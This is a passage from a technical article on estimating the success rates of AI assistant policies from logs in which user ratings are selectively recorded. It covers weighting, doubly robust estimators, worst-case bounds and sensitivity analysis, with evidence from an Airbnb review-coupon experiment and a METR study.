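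| What the variable predicts | Effect on bias | Effect on variance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recording nor outcome | None | None |
| Recording only | None | Increases it |
| Outcome only | None | Reduces it |
| Both | Reduces it | Reduces it |

Weighting by a variable that predicts recording but not the outcome increases variance without reducing bias. Suppose half of 10,000 sessions take place on computers, where users rate 50% of them, and half on phones, where users rate 5%. Success is equally common on both, so the plain average of the 2,750 ratings is already unbiased. Weighting by device gives each phone rating a weight of 20 and each computer rating a weight of 2, which triples the variance of the estimate. In practice such variables are hard to leave out, because analysts can rarely be sure that a strong predictor of recording is unrelated to the outcome.

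A variable that predicts only the outcome makes the estimate more precise, because estimated weights correct for chance imbalances. Little and Vartivarian conclude that analysts should look first for variables that predict the outcome. They also warn that weighting can increase the bias if outcomes are not missing at random within the groups.

Some relevant variables arise only after the action. Suppose 20% of the assistant's immediate answers produce an error message. In those sessions, users succeed 10% of the time and leave a rating 10% of the time. In the other sessions, they succeed 60% of the time and leave a rating 50% of the time. The true success rate is 0.50, but the success rate among rated sessions is 0.576, and weighting by context and action alone doesn't change it. Adding the error message to the features brings the estimate to 0.50.

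Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, recommend using such later variables, especially when a long time passes between the action and the recording. These variables belong only in the recording weight. The policy weight must use the probabilities with which the system chose its action, before any error message appeared.

### Why the log cannot test the assumption

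If the context or the action predicts O, the outcomes are not missing completely at random. No similar check can establish that they are missing at random, because the analyst would have to compare recorded and unrecorded outcomes within the same context and action, and the log does not contain the unrecorded ones.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved this in general. For any fitted model in which recording depends on the missing outcomes, they constructed another that fits the log exactly as well but in which the outcomes are missing at random. The new model keeps the original's predictions about which outcomes go unrecorded and about the values of the recorded ones. It replaces only the predictions about the missing outcomes, which can't be checked against the log.

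The two explanations for the log of 1,000 coding sessions are such a pair. One has 450 successes among the 800 blanks, and the other has 200.

Tests of missingness at random depend on an assumption about how the outcomes are distributed. If an analyst assumes that satisfaction scores follow a bell curve, a log with few low scores looks like evidence that dissatisfied users don't leave ratings. But a population with few dissatisfied users would produce the same log. Molenberghs and colleagues therefore consider such tests informative only when the analyst already has strong reasons to believe in a particular family of models.

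### "Missing not at random" in recommender research

In papers on recommender systems, "missing not at random" often describes outcomes whose recording depends only on the logged context or on an item's position on the screen. In Rubin's terms, those outcomes are missing at random. The phrase in these papers seems to mean only that some outcomes are more likely to be recorded than others.

Takahashi and colleagues use the phrase in this way for ranked lists of five items, where recording becomes less likely further down the list. Wei and colleagues use it in Rubin's sense, for rewards whose recording depends on the reward itself. A reader can tell which meaning applies by checking whether the outcome appears in the formula for the recording probability. If it doesn't, and the log contains every variable in the formula, a developer can estimate the probability from the log.

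Let e_k(X) be the recording probability at position k and r_k the mean outcome there. The shortfall from using policy weights alone is then

E[ Σ_a π(a|X) r_k(X,a) (1 − e_k(X)) ]

which Takahashi and colleagues write as E[q(1−θ)]. Their estimator removes it by weighting twice:

V̂_k = (1/n) Σ_i w_i · [ O_ik / e_k(X_i) ] · R_ik

Here w is a policy weight based on the category of the item at position k, not the item itself. The simulations have 500 actions but only five categories, so category weights vary much less than item weights. Category weights are valid only if an item's category captures everything about it that affects the outcome, a condition Takahashi and colleagues built into their simulated data.

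Across 100 random seeds, the estimator performed better with a crude estimate of e_k that ignores context than with the true probabilities. The researchers attribute its high variance with the true probabilities to dividing by two probabilities at once. The crude estimate makes the estimator biased because the omitted context affects both recording and the outcome.

The method also requires a log that records O. Click logs often don't, because an item the user never saw and an item the user saw and skipped both appear as no click.

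### Adding an outcome model

Instead of modelling recording, an analyst can fit a model r̂(X,A) of the outcome to the recorded sessions and apply it to all of them. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ_i { Σ_a π(a|X_i) r̂(X_i,a) + [π/π0] · [O_i/ê_i] · (R_i − r̂(X_i,A_i)) }

The first part is the outcome model's prediction for the target policy, and the rest corrects that prediction using the model's weighted errors in the recorded sessions. Bang and Robins (2005) credit Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, among others, with proposing estimators of this form for missing data, and Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing in 1999 that these estimators are doubly robust. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applies the idea to policy values, using policy weights only. Bia and colleagues give a version that uses both action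 and recording probabilities to estimate the mean outcome of a single action.

To see why one correct part is enough, hold the context and action fixed. Under missingness at random, O and R are then unrelated, so the mean of O·(R − r̂) is e·(r − r̂). Averaging over the logging policy's actions gives

E[V̂_DR] − V(π) = E[ Σ_a π(a|X) · (r̂ − r) · (1 − π0·e / (π̂0·ê)) ]

where π̂0 is the action probability that the analyst uses. The right-hand side is zero if the outcome model is correct or if the weights are correct. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose r̂ is 0.10 too high everywhere and ê is 25% too high. The bias is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, whereas the outcome model alone would be off by 0.10 and the weights alone by a fifth of the policy value.

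The same thing happens in the example with 10,000 sessions, where the true value is 0.74. If the outcome model wrongly predicts a success rate of 0.6 for both actions but the weights are right, the correction adds 0.14 and the estimate is 0.74. If the outcome model has the right rates, 0.5 and 0.8, but the developer computes the weights from the overall recording rate of 42% for both actions, the model's errors average to zero within each action and the estimate is again 0.74. With both mistakes, the estimate is 0.614.

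The bias formula treats the fitted models as fixed, which is correct if the analyst fits them to separate data. Bia and colleagues therefore fit the models on one part of the data, compute the estimate on another, and swap the parts. Because the models' errors are multiplied together, each error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) for the product to shrink faster than ordinary sampling error, which falls as n^(−1/2). This lets analysts use flexible machine-learning models, even though these often converge slowly.

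Experiments support the method. Dudík and colleagues used nine classification data sets. They revealed the loss for only one randomly chosen label per example and repeated this 500 times. Using only the outcome model gave a much larger bias than the other estimators. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of people, using data without missing outcomes. Plain weighting failed in 6.3% of test settings when it used the exact action probabilities and in 37% to 63% when it used estimates. Using estimates barely changed the doubly robust estimator's results. The plain weighting result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that estimated action probabilities usually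 work better than true ones. A likely reason is that Li estimated each person's probability from other people's data, which removes the correction for chance imbalances that makes estimated weights useful.

Double robustness does not protect against bias when recording depends on the outcome. In the variant of the example where users mark failures more often than successes, the fitted outcome model, the weights fitted by action and the doubly robust estimator all give 0.36 instead of 0.74. Their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is correct, because all three assume the recorded outcomes are typical of the missing ones.

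Even if the developer knew the true success rates and used them as r̂, the estimate would still be wrong. The recorded sessions would succeed less often than predicted, so the correction would subtract 0.38 from the right answer of 0.74. For developers who don't know e(X,A,R), Bia and colleagues offer a separate method that requires an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of recording but doesn't affect the outcome.

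### Large weights and what capping them costs

Correct weights can still leave an estimate imprecise. In the 10,000-session example, each recorded session with action b has a combined weight of 40, and each with action a has a weight of 0.5. The 200 recorded sessions with b therefore account for 80% of the total weight, though they are fewer than 5% of the 4,200 recorded sessions.

A common summary of this problem is the *effective sample size*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

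n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes the effective sample size as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample. Here it is 10,000² / 321,000, or about 312. If users had marked every session, it would have been 3,077 with the policy weights alone.

*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that Kish's approach assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, so it only approximates precision. The mean of a simple random sample of 312 outcomes would have a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 0.025, close to the self-normalised estimate's 0.023. The plain weighted sum with known weights has a much larger standard error, 0.050, because it also varies with how many sessions with b happen to get a mark. A doubly robust estimator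 with the correct success rates reduces the standard error to 0.023.

The effective sample size is misleading if the weights are wrong. The biased estimate of 0.633, which leaves out the recording weight, has the higher effective sample size, 939. In Li's tests, effective sample size ranked the settings by risk of error fairly well when the action probabilities were exact, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a poor model of those probabilities, the score fell to 0.05, so the settings that looked safest were usually the riskiest. Even with exact probabilities, effective sample size was weak at ranking policies within a single log.

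Analysts often cap large weights to reduce the variance. With a cap of 20, the estimate in the example becomes (0.5 × 2,000 + 20 × 160) / 10,000 = 0.42 instead of 0.74. The standard error falls from 0.050 to 0.025, which is too small a reduction to justify a bias of −0.32. In a log of 100 sessions, the bias would be the same but the variance would be a hundred times larger, so the cap would reduce the root mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.41. The cap reduces this error only in logs of fewer than about 184 sessions. Self-normalising makes the bias smaller, since dividing by the total of the capped weights gives 0.70.

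*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap on the weights by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error. Its bound on the bias grows with the share of weights above the cap. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that results are sensitive to the cap and that a good cap is hard to choose. Capping recording weights also calls for caution because the kinds of session least often recorded tend to have the largest weights, so a cap undoes part of the correction where the largest share of outcomes is missing.

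### Sessions that never get a recorded outcome

Weighting cannot account for a kind of session whose outcomes are never recorded, because there are no outcomes to weight. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) study the same problem for actions that the logging policy never picks. They prove that the weighted estimate leaves out exactly the part of the target policy's average outcome that comes from those actions. This error is a bias, so neither capping the weights nor collecting a larger log removes it. The result also applies to actions whose outcomes are never recorded. If users never marked a session with b, the missing part would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is why the estimate in that case was 0.10 instead of 0.74.

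The direction of the error depends on how the developer scores outcomes. If scores run from −1 to 0, leaving a session out counts it as 0, the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which a developer picks the policy with the highest estimate. However large the log, the developer can choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if the worse policy picks unsupported actions 60% of the time.

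The usual diagnostics can miss this failure. If no session with b has a mark, all the remaining weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 4,000 out of 4,000 recorded sessions, the best possible figure. A logistic regression may also give sessions with b a small but positive ê. The large weight this implies never enters the estimate, because none of those sessions has a recorded outcome.

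The developer should count the recorded outcomes for each kind of session that matters to the target policy. A count of zero can occur by chance. At the 0.6% rating rate of Google's coding assistant, 500 turns would contain no rating about 5% of the time. A zero count can also be permanent, as when an app has no rating button.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for training a policy on such logs. The first is to bar the policy from unsupported actions, which here would mean never asking a clarifying question first. The second is to fill in the missing outcomes from a model. If the developer assumed a success rate of 0.5 for b, the estimate would be 0.50, and the developer could not tell from the recorded outcomes that the assumption was 0.3 too low. The third is to allow only policies that seldom pick unsupported actions, which worked best for them and took little computation.

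These remedies help less when outcomes are never recorded for some users, rather than for some actions. A developer can stop the assistant from asking clarifying questions, but can't turn away everyone whose app has no rating button. The remaining options are to report a value for the other users only, which is a different quantity from V(π), or to get the missing outcomes from another source.

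## When recording depends on the outcome: the size of the bias and its bounds

When recording depends on the outcome, even a perfectly fitted recording model gives the wrong weights. The model can only estimate how often users leave a mark for each context and action, but the correct weight also depends on whether the session succeeded.

### The bias that remains after weighting

Let e(X,A,R) be the true recording probability. With enough data, a classifier that uses only the context and the action learns the average of this probability over outcomes:

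ê(X,A) = E[ e(X,A,R) | X,A ]

If the policy weights are correct, an estimate that uses ê has mean

E[V̂] = E_π[ E[ e(X,A,R) · R | X,A ] / ê(X,A) ]

where E_π is the average over contexts as they arrive and actions as the target policy would pick them. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The product of the means here is ê(X,A) · r(X,A). Dividing it by ê leaves r, whose average is V(π), so the bias is

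E[V̂] − V(π) = E_π[ Cov(R, e(X,A,R) | X,A) / ê(X,A) ]

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions with the same type of request and the same action, and 7,000 of them succeed. Users mark 10% of successes and 30% of failures, so the log holds 700 successes, 900 failures and 8,400 blanks. The complete-case success rate is 700/1,600 = 0.4375, which is 0.2625 below the true rate of 0.70. Weighting by the inverse of the overall recording rate, 0.16, counts each recorded success as 6.25 successes, so the estimate is again 6.25 × 700 / 10,000 = 0.4375. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance between recording and success is 0.07 − 0.70 × 0.16 = −0.042, and −0.042/0.16 = −0.2625. With the true recording probability for successes, 0.10, each recorded success counts as 10, and the estimate is 0.70.

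For outcomes that are either successes or failures, let k be the number of times as often users record successes as failures. Here k is 1/3. The bias for a given context and action is then

r(1−r)(k−1) / (rk + 1 − r)

Only the ratio of the two recording rates matters. If a more prominent rating button doubled both rates, the log would hold 1,400 successes and 1,800 failures, and the complete-case rate would still be 0.4375. The formula also implies that, for any given k, the size of the bias is at most |1 − √k| / (1 + √k), which is 0.17 if k is 2 or 1/2 and 0.27 if k is 3 or 1/3. The bias is small when nearly all sessions succeed, but it can still be large relative to the failure rate. If 1% of sessions fail and k is 1/3, the recorded failure rate is 2.9%.

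The bias is positive if users are more likely to record good outcomes and negative if they are more likely to record bad ones. In an advertising example from Wei and colleagues, good outcomes go missing because customers who make expensive purchases often click an advertisement on a phone and buy on a computer, which breaks the link between the click and the purchase. The log always shows when a customer bought nothing, so estimates based on it are too low for the advertisements that lead to the largest sales.

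The bias can also be zero even though recording depends on the outcome. Suppose users give one, three or five stars, each a third of the time, and record 30% of the one-star and five-star scores but only 10% of the three-star scores. The recorded mean is three stars, which is correct. But this depends on the mix of scores. If 60% were five stars, 20% three stars and 20% one star, the recorded mean would be 3.92 instead of 3.80. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the bias for a given context and action is zero only if users record both equally often or the outcome never varies. Biases of opposite sign in different contexts can also cancel, but a developer can't count on that.

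### Why a larger log does not help

Collecting more sessions does not reduce the bias, because the number of sessions does not appear in the bias formula. In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval around the complete-case rate runs from 0.413 to 0.462. With a million sessions it would run from 0.435 to 0.440, so the developer would be more confident in an equally biased estimate. Wang and colleagues observed this effect in their simulation of sessions that stop partway. Their 95% intervals computed from recorded steps alone contained the true value in 90.4% of runs with 500 trajectories and in only 82.0% with 1,000.

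The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived another form of the error in 2018, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies to a large online survey. For a log of n sessions with m recorded outcomes,

recorded mean − true mean = ρ · √((n − m)/m) · σ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcome and whether it was recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example, ρ is −0.25, the square root is 2.29 and σ is 0.458, which again gives −0.2625. Three randomly chosen sessions would give an estimate with about the same typical error as these 1,600 ratings. An analyst can't calculate ρ from the recorded outcomes alone.

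Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, objected that this correlation is relevant only to estimating a population average, and that the same survey did well at the goals it was designed for. Their objection matters here because developers often care less about a policy's exact value than about which of two policies is better.

### Comparing two policies

Write b(X,A) for the ratio inside the bias formula, Cov(R, e | X,A) / ê(X,A). The error in the estimated difference between policies π1 and π2 is

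E[ Σ_a (π1(a|X) − π2(a|X)) · b(X,a) ]

This is zero if b is the same for every action within each context, since each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Having the same k for every action doesn't guarantee this, because b also depends on the success rate. For example, if k is 1/3 for two actions that succeed in 50% and 80% of sessions, the recorded rates are 25% and 57%. The actions are still ranked correctly, and the difference between them is slightly too large, at 32 percentage points instead of 30.

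When all requests are of one type, a shared k cannot reverse the order of two actions, because it multiplies both actions' odds of success by the same number. But it can reverse the order of two policies when there are several types of request. Suppose half of all requests are for coding and half are for writing. One policy succeeds in 62% of each. Another succeeds in 30% of coding sessions and 90% of writing sessions, or 60% overall. If k is 1/3 for both policies and both types of request, the estimates are 0.35 for the better policy and 0.44 for the worse one, even though the developer has weighted by type of request.

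A reversal is even easier when k differs between actions. Suppose asking a clarifying question succeeds in 70% of sessions and answering immediately succeeds in 60%. If k is 1/3 after a question and 1 after an immediate answer, the recorded success rates are 44% and 60%. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* likewise warns that estimated effects are more sensitive to biases in opposite directions in the two groups than to biases in the same direction. Selective recording can also hide a difference completely. In the film ratings that Wang and colleagues describe, comedy and horror could appear equally popular because the log holds only high scores for both.

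In one test by Wang and colleagues, biased estimates still ranked four treatment policies in the same order as the complete data did. They took 4,490 complete records of intensive-care patients with sepsis and deleted the later steps of some, using an exit rule that depended on the patient's next state. The estimates from the recorded steps were 0.57 to 0.72 too low. The matching order is weak evidence, because the values of three of the policies were much closer together than the estimates' standard errors.

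### Different success rates, the same log

The developer could remove the bias by using the true recording probabilities, but the log in the example doesn't contain enough information to find them. Recorded successes are 7% of sessions and recorded failures are 9%. These two numbers can't determine the three unknowns, which are the success rate, the recording rate for successes and the recording rate for failures. Every row of this table produces the same log.

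| True success rate | Share of successes recorded | Share of failures recorded | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| 0.21 | 34% | 11.3% | 3 |
| 0.44 | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 0.61 | 11.5% | 23% | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |
| 0.91 | 7.7% | 100% | 1/13 |

Splitting the sessions by more logged variables doesn't help, because each new group adds two known numbers and three unknowns. Solving for the unknowns requires an assumption that links the groups, for example that some variable is related to the outcome but not to recording once the outcome is fixed.

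Knowing the mathematical form of the recording rule isn't enough either. Miao, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, construct pairs of explanations that have the same form but can't be told apart from the data. In one pair, a satisfaction score R, for example, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the log-odds of recording it are a linear function of R. The mean score could be 1 with log-odds of −3/2 + R, so that high scores are more likely to be recorded, or 2 with log-odds of 3/2 − R, so that low scores are more likely to be recorded. Both explanations predict the same distribution of recorded scores and the same proportion of missing ones.

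Miao and colleagues prove that an analyst who knows whether high or low scores are more likely to go unrecorded can choose between these two explanations. The analyst could also choose if the recording rule had a *probit* form, which is based on the bell curve and approaches zero faster than the logistic form used here. But both approaches rely on the assumption that the scores of all users, including those who left no rating, follow a bell curve. A fitting program may return a precise estimate of k, but the precision comes from that assumption.

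Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, asked when a model that assumes data are missing at random can fit a log and still give the true distribution of outcomes. If a session can have only one kind of gap, such as a blank mark, this is possible only if the outcomes really are missing at random, so a developer who wrongly assumes they are gets the distribution wrong. If sessions can stop at several different points, the wrong assumption can sometimes still give the right distribution.

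Some statistical tests are designed to distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Missing at Random or Not*, but it relies on an instrumental variable, so its result is only as reliable as the assumptions about that variable.

### Worst-case bounds

A developer can bound the success rate without any assumption about recording. The rate is 700/10,000 = 0.07 if all 8,400 unrecorded sessions failed, and 9,100/10,000 = 0.91 if they all succeeded. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the example he used to explain it, in which researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them by then.

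For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bounds on the value of a target policy are

E[ (π/π0) O R ] ≤ V(π) ≤ E[ (π/π0) O R ] + E[ (π/π0) (1 − O) ]

The last term is the width, which equals the share of outcomes that would go unrecorded if the target policy were in use. In the earlier two-action example, counting unrecorded outcomes as zero gave 0.114, which is a poor estimate of the target policy's value but the correct lower bound. The width is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the upper bound is 0.934, and the true value of 0.74 lies between the two bounds.

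These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that narrowing them requires another assumption, because every value between them is possible under some recording rule. Logging more sessions makes the estimate of each bound more precise but doesn't bring the bounds closer together. If outcomes have no upper or lower limit, the bounds don't exist. A developer who measures success by revenue, for example, would have to assume a maximum for each session.

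For most chat products, such bounds are too wide to be useful. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped develop a similar analysis for surveys in the 1950s but later played it down for this reason. With ratings on 0.6% of turns, as in the log of Google's coding assistant, the bounds on the share of turns that users liked would be 0.994 wide. Comparing two separately logged versions is harder still, because the width of the bounds on their difference is the sum of their missing shares. If fewer than half of each version's outcomes are recorded, the worst-case bounds always include zero, so they can never show which version is better.

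Manski answers that stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions, and that the analyst should show this trade-off. The worst-case bounds show how much of a conclusion comes from the data. In the main example, they rule out a claimed success rate of 95% because the log contains too many failures. The bounds are much more useful when few outcomes are missing. A deployment that records 86.5% of its outcomes would have bounds only 0.135 wide.

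Assumptions much weaker than missingness at random can narrow the bounds. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical randomised comparison in which a treatment raises the risk of an outcome by 0.17. About 21% of outcomes are missing, some for reasons related to the outcome and some not.

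| Assumption | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Where the gap is related to the outcome, risk is at least as high as in recorded cases | 0.00 to 0.33 |
| The same, and at most 80% of gaps are related to the outcome | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Where the gap is related to the outcome, risk is between a third and three times that in recorded cases | 0.04 to 0.29 |

The last two sets of bounds show that the effect is positive but don't determine its exact size. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a developer who is sure only that users record failures at least as often as successes can raise the lower bound from 0.07 to 0.44.

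Another option is to assume that several groups have the same success rate and take the range where their bounds overlap. Manski gives an example in which the bounds on patients' survival rate are 0.4 to 0.7 for one clinician, 0.2 to 0.6 for a second and 0.5 to 1 for a third. If the true survival rate is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer who shows a rating prompt to a random half of users could combine the bounds for the two halves this way, provided the prompt doesn't change how often sessions succeed.

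Wide bounds can also support a decision. Suppose the developer knows that the current assistant has a success rate of 0.60, and the log with 700 successes and 900 failures comes from a trial of a new one. Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Switching could lower the success rate by up to 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53, while staying could miss an improvement of up to 0.91 − 0.60 = 0.31, so under this rule the developer should keep the current assistant. That choice is wrong here because the new assistant's true rate is 0.70, but it is reasonable for a developer who knows nothing about how users decide to leave ratings.

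### Sensitivity analysis and the tipping point

A sensitivity analysis shows how the estimate changes as k varies. Each recorded success stands for 1/k times as many sessions as each recorded failure, so the success rate is

r(k) = 700 / (700 + 900k)

This gives 0.21 for k = 3, 0.44 for k = 1, 0.61 for k = 1/2 and 0.70 for k = 1/3. The worst-case bounds come from the same calculation at the most extreme values of k that the log allows, 10.3 and 1/13.

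Suppose the developer claims that the new assistant has a success rate above 0.60. Setting r(k) to 0.60 gives the *tipping point*, k = 0.52. The claim is true only if k is lower, meaning that users record failures more than 1.93 times as often as successes. Because of sampling error, k must be below about 0.47 for the whole 95% confidence interval to be above 0.60. The developer can also express the tipping point as a success rate among the unrecorded sessions, which may be easier to judge. The overall rate exceeds 0.60 only if more than 63% of those 8,400 sessions succeeded, compared with 44% of the recorded ones.

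Comparing two versions requires a k for each. Suppose another version's log has 800 recorded successes and 800 recorded failures out of 10,000 sessions. Its recorded success rate of 0.50 is higher than 0.4375, and its rate is still higher after correction if both versions have the same k. But the order reverses if k for the version with 700 successes is less than 0.78 times the other's. The developer may know little about either k but still have good reason to think they are similar, for example because both versions have the same users and rating button.

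Rotnitzky, Robins and Scharfstein (1998), in *Semiparametric regression for repeated outcomes with nonignorable nonresponse*, developed this kind of analysis for weighted estimators. They found that estimating the strength of selection together with the quantity of interest may be difficult or impossible. They therefore proposed treating the strength as known and repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values, and applied this to an AIDS trial. Later work by Rotnitzky, Scharfstein, Robins and others used *exponential tilting*, as *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) recounts. An exponential tilt assumes that the unrecorded outcomes have the same distribution as the recorded ones, except that the probability of each value r is multiplied by exp(γr) and rescaled so that the total is 1:

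P(R=r | X, A, O=0) ∝ P(R=r | X, A, O=1) · exp(γr)

By Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to a model of recording in which

log[ P(O=0 | X,A,R) / P(O=1 | X,A,R) ] = h(X,A) + γR

where h can be any function of the context and the action. If γ is 0, outcomes are missing at random. If it is positive, higher outcomes are more likely to go unrecorded. For each value of γ, the recording weight is 1 + exp(h(X,A) + γR), and the analyst finds h by requiring the weights to average 1 over all sessions with the same context and action, counting blanks as zero.

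When the outcome is success or failure, exp(γ) is a ratio of odds, while k is a ratio of probabilities. In the example, the unrecorded sessions include 6,300 successes and 2,100 failures, so their odds of success are 3. The odds among the recorded sessions are 7/9. Dividing 3 by 7/9 gives exp(γ) = 3.86, so γ is 1.35. Solving for h then gives weights of 10 for successes and 3.33 for failures, which are the true weights. The tipping point is γ = 0.79. If users rarely record either outcome, exp(γ) is close to 1/k. The tilt is more flexible than k because it also works for scores with many levels, and its recording probabilities cannot exceed 1.

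Changing k or γ in this way doesn't affect how well the model fits the log. *A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* treats this as a general principle of sensitivity analysis and notes that models that assume a particular distribution for the outcomes can violate it.

### Choosing a plausible range for k

In a sensitivity analysis, the developer doesn't have to settle on a single value of k, which the log can't determine, but only has to judge whether k is likely to be above or below the tipping point. Readers who disagree can see what their own value would imply. Any choice of k may still seem arbitrary, and Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Comment*, raised a related worry about Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins's work on patients who drop out of studies. Different assumptions about dropout can change the results greatly, so they advised caution about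 any conclusion that relies on such adjustments. Reporting the complete-case rate doesn't avoid the choice, because it assumes that k is exactly 1.

Knowledge about the overall success rate can narrow the range, as *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) suggests for medical risk models. If earlier audits of similar assistants put the rate between 0.55 and 0.75, k must be between 0.26 and 0.64. That rules out missingness at random but doesn't settle whether the policy beats 0.60. Following up a random sample of the unrecorded sessions would narrow the range further.

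Developers can also ask people who know the users. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* cites statisticians who recommend describing selection with very few parameters, so that experts can meaningfully express their beliefs about it. The resulting analysis reflects those beliefs, and the statisticians don't present it as an estimate of the truth.

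A third approach, which *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) proposes, compares the outcome's effect on recording with that of a logged variable. Suppose the odds that a user leaves a rating are four times as high on a computer as on a phone, a difference of 1.39 in log-odds. At the tipping point of γ = 0.79, success would have to reduce the log-odds of a rating by a little over half that difference. If device is the strongest logged predictor of rating, developers would disagree about whether such an effect is plausible. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest a similar benchmark but call it a heuristic, and say that principled methods for setting these parameters still need work. Their caution is justified, because satisfaction could easily affect whether people leave a rating more than any logged variable does.

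## Evidence of selective recording in platforms and AI evaluations

A log alone can't show whether recording depends on the outcome, so the best-documented cases all rely on outside information. This information came from paying silent users to respond, asking people what they had held back, or rerunning tests that had crashed.

### Paid reviews on Airbnb

The most informative case is an experiment that Airbnb, the short-term rental marketplace, ran from April 2014 to May 2016. Fradkin and Holtz, who both worked for Airbnb during part of the research, analysed the results in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market* (2022). The experiment covered 654,868 listings that had no reviews and whose guest had not written one within about eight or nine days of checking out. Airbnb emailed the guests of a random half of these listings an offer of a $25 coupon in return for a review, and sent the other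 guests an ordinary reminder.

The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.19% to 37.05% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The increase differed from one rating to another:

| Rating | Share of stays, reminder only | Share of stays, coupon offer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.42% | 0.62% | 48% |
| 2 stars | 0.45% | 0.76% | 69% |
| 3 stars | 1.40% | 2.84% | 103% |
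| 4 stars | 6.71% | 11.35% | 69% |
| 5 stars | 15.21% | 21.49% | 41% |
| No review | 75.81% | 62.95% | |

Because Airbnb picked the listings at random, both groups should have the same share of stays at each rating, including stays that nobody reviewed. The last column therefore shows how much the coupon raised the recording probability for each rating. Three-star reviews doubled, while five-star reviews rose by 41%. If recording didn't depend on the rating in either group, every row would show the same percentage increase. This means the ratings aren't missing completely at random, unless the coupon changed the ratings themselves. Gratitude for a coupon would more likely raise a rating than lower it, so it can't easily explain the fall in the average.

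If the coupon only added reviews and left the others unchanged, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, so the ordinary log was too favourable. The size of the bias also depends on the 63% of guests who ignored the coupon. If they would have rated their stays like the guests who responded to it, the average over all stays would be about 4.33 stars, and the ordinary average would be 0.15 stars too high. Without that assumption, the worst-case bounds on the average from the coupon group are 2.26 and 4.78 stars.

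Guests with middling experiences most needed a coupon to leave a review, and one-star reviews rose only slightly more than five-star ones. Other research that Fradkin and Holtz cite also found that people with moderate experiences tend to stay silent. A developer could miss this pattern by using a model, such as an exponential tilt, in which silence becomes steadily more or less likely as the score rises.

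Logged variables explain some of the selection. Reviewed stays in the coupon group cost about 5% less than those in the reminder group and were slightly shorter, probably because a $25 coupon appeals most to guests on a budget. Cheaper stays may also be worse, and an analyst could adjust for price. But reviewers in the two groups had given five stars equally often on earlier trips, so the coupon had not simply attracted harsher reviewers.

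The complaint records more directly suggest that recording depends on the outcome. Within the coupon group, stays that still had no review were more likely to have led to a complaint than reviewed stays. An analyst could add complaints to the recording model, but only about 1% of stays lead to one, so the adjustment would not capture ordinary disappointment. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against ratings missing completely at random, and moderate evidence that recording depends on the outcome even after adjusting for everything in the log.

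*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024), which cites a 2015 study by Nosko and Tadelis, describes the same bias as in Airbnb's log, with buyers less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience. AI assistants' logs may not err in the same direction, because users can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down without offending anyone, while Airbnb guests publicly review hosts who are also reviewing them.

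### Tasks that developers kept out of a trial

People can also keep an interaction out of the data before it begins. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem when trying to measure how much AI tools speed up software development. In its first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers described each task they planned to do and recorded how long it took, after METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

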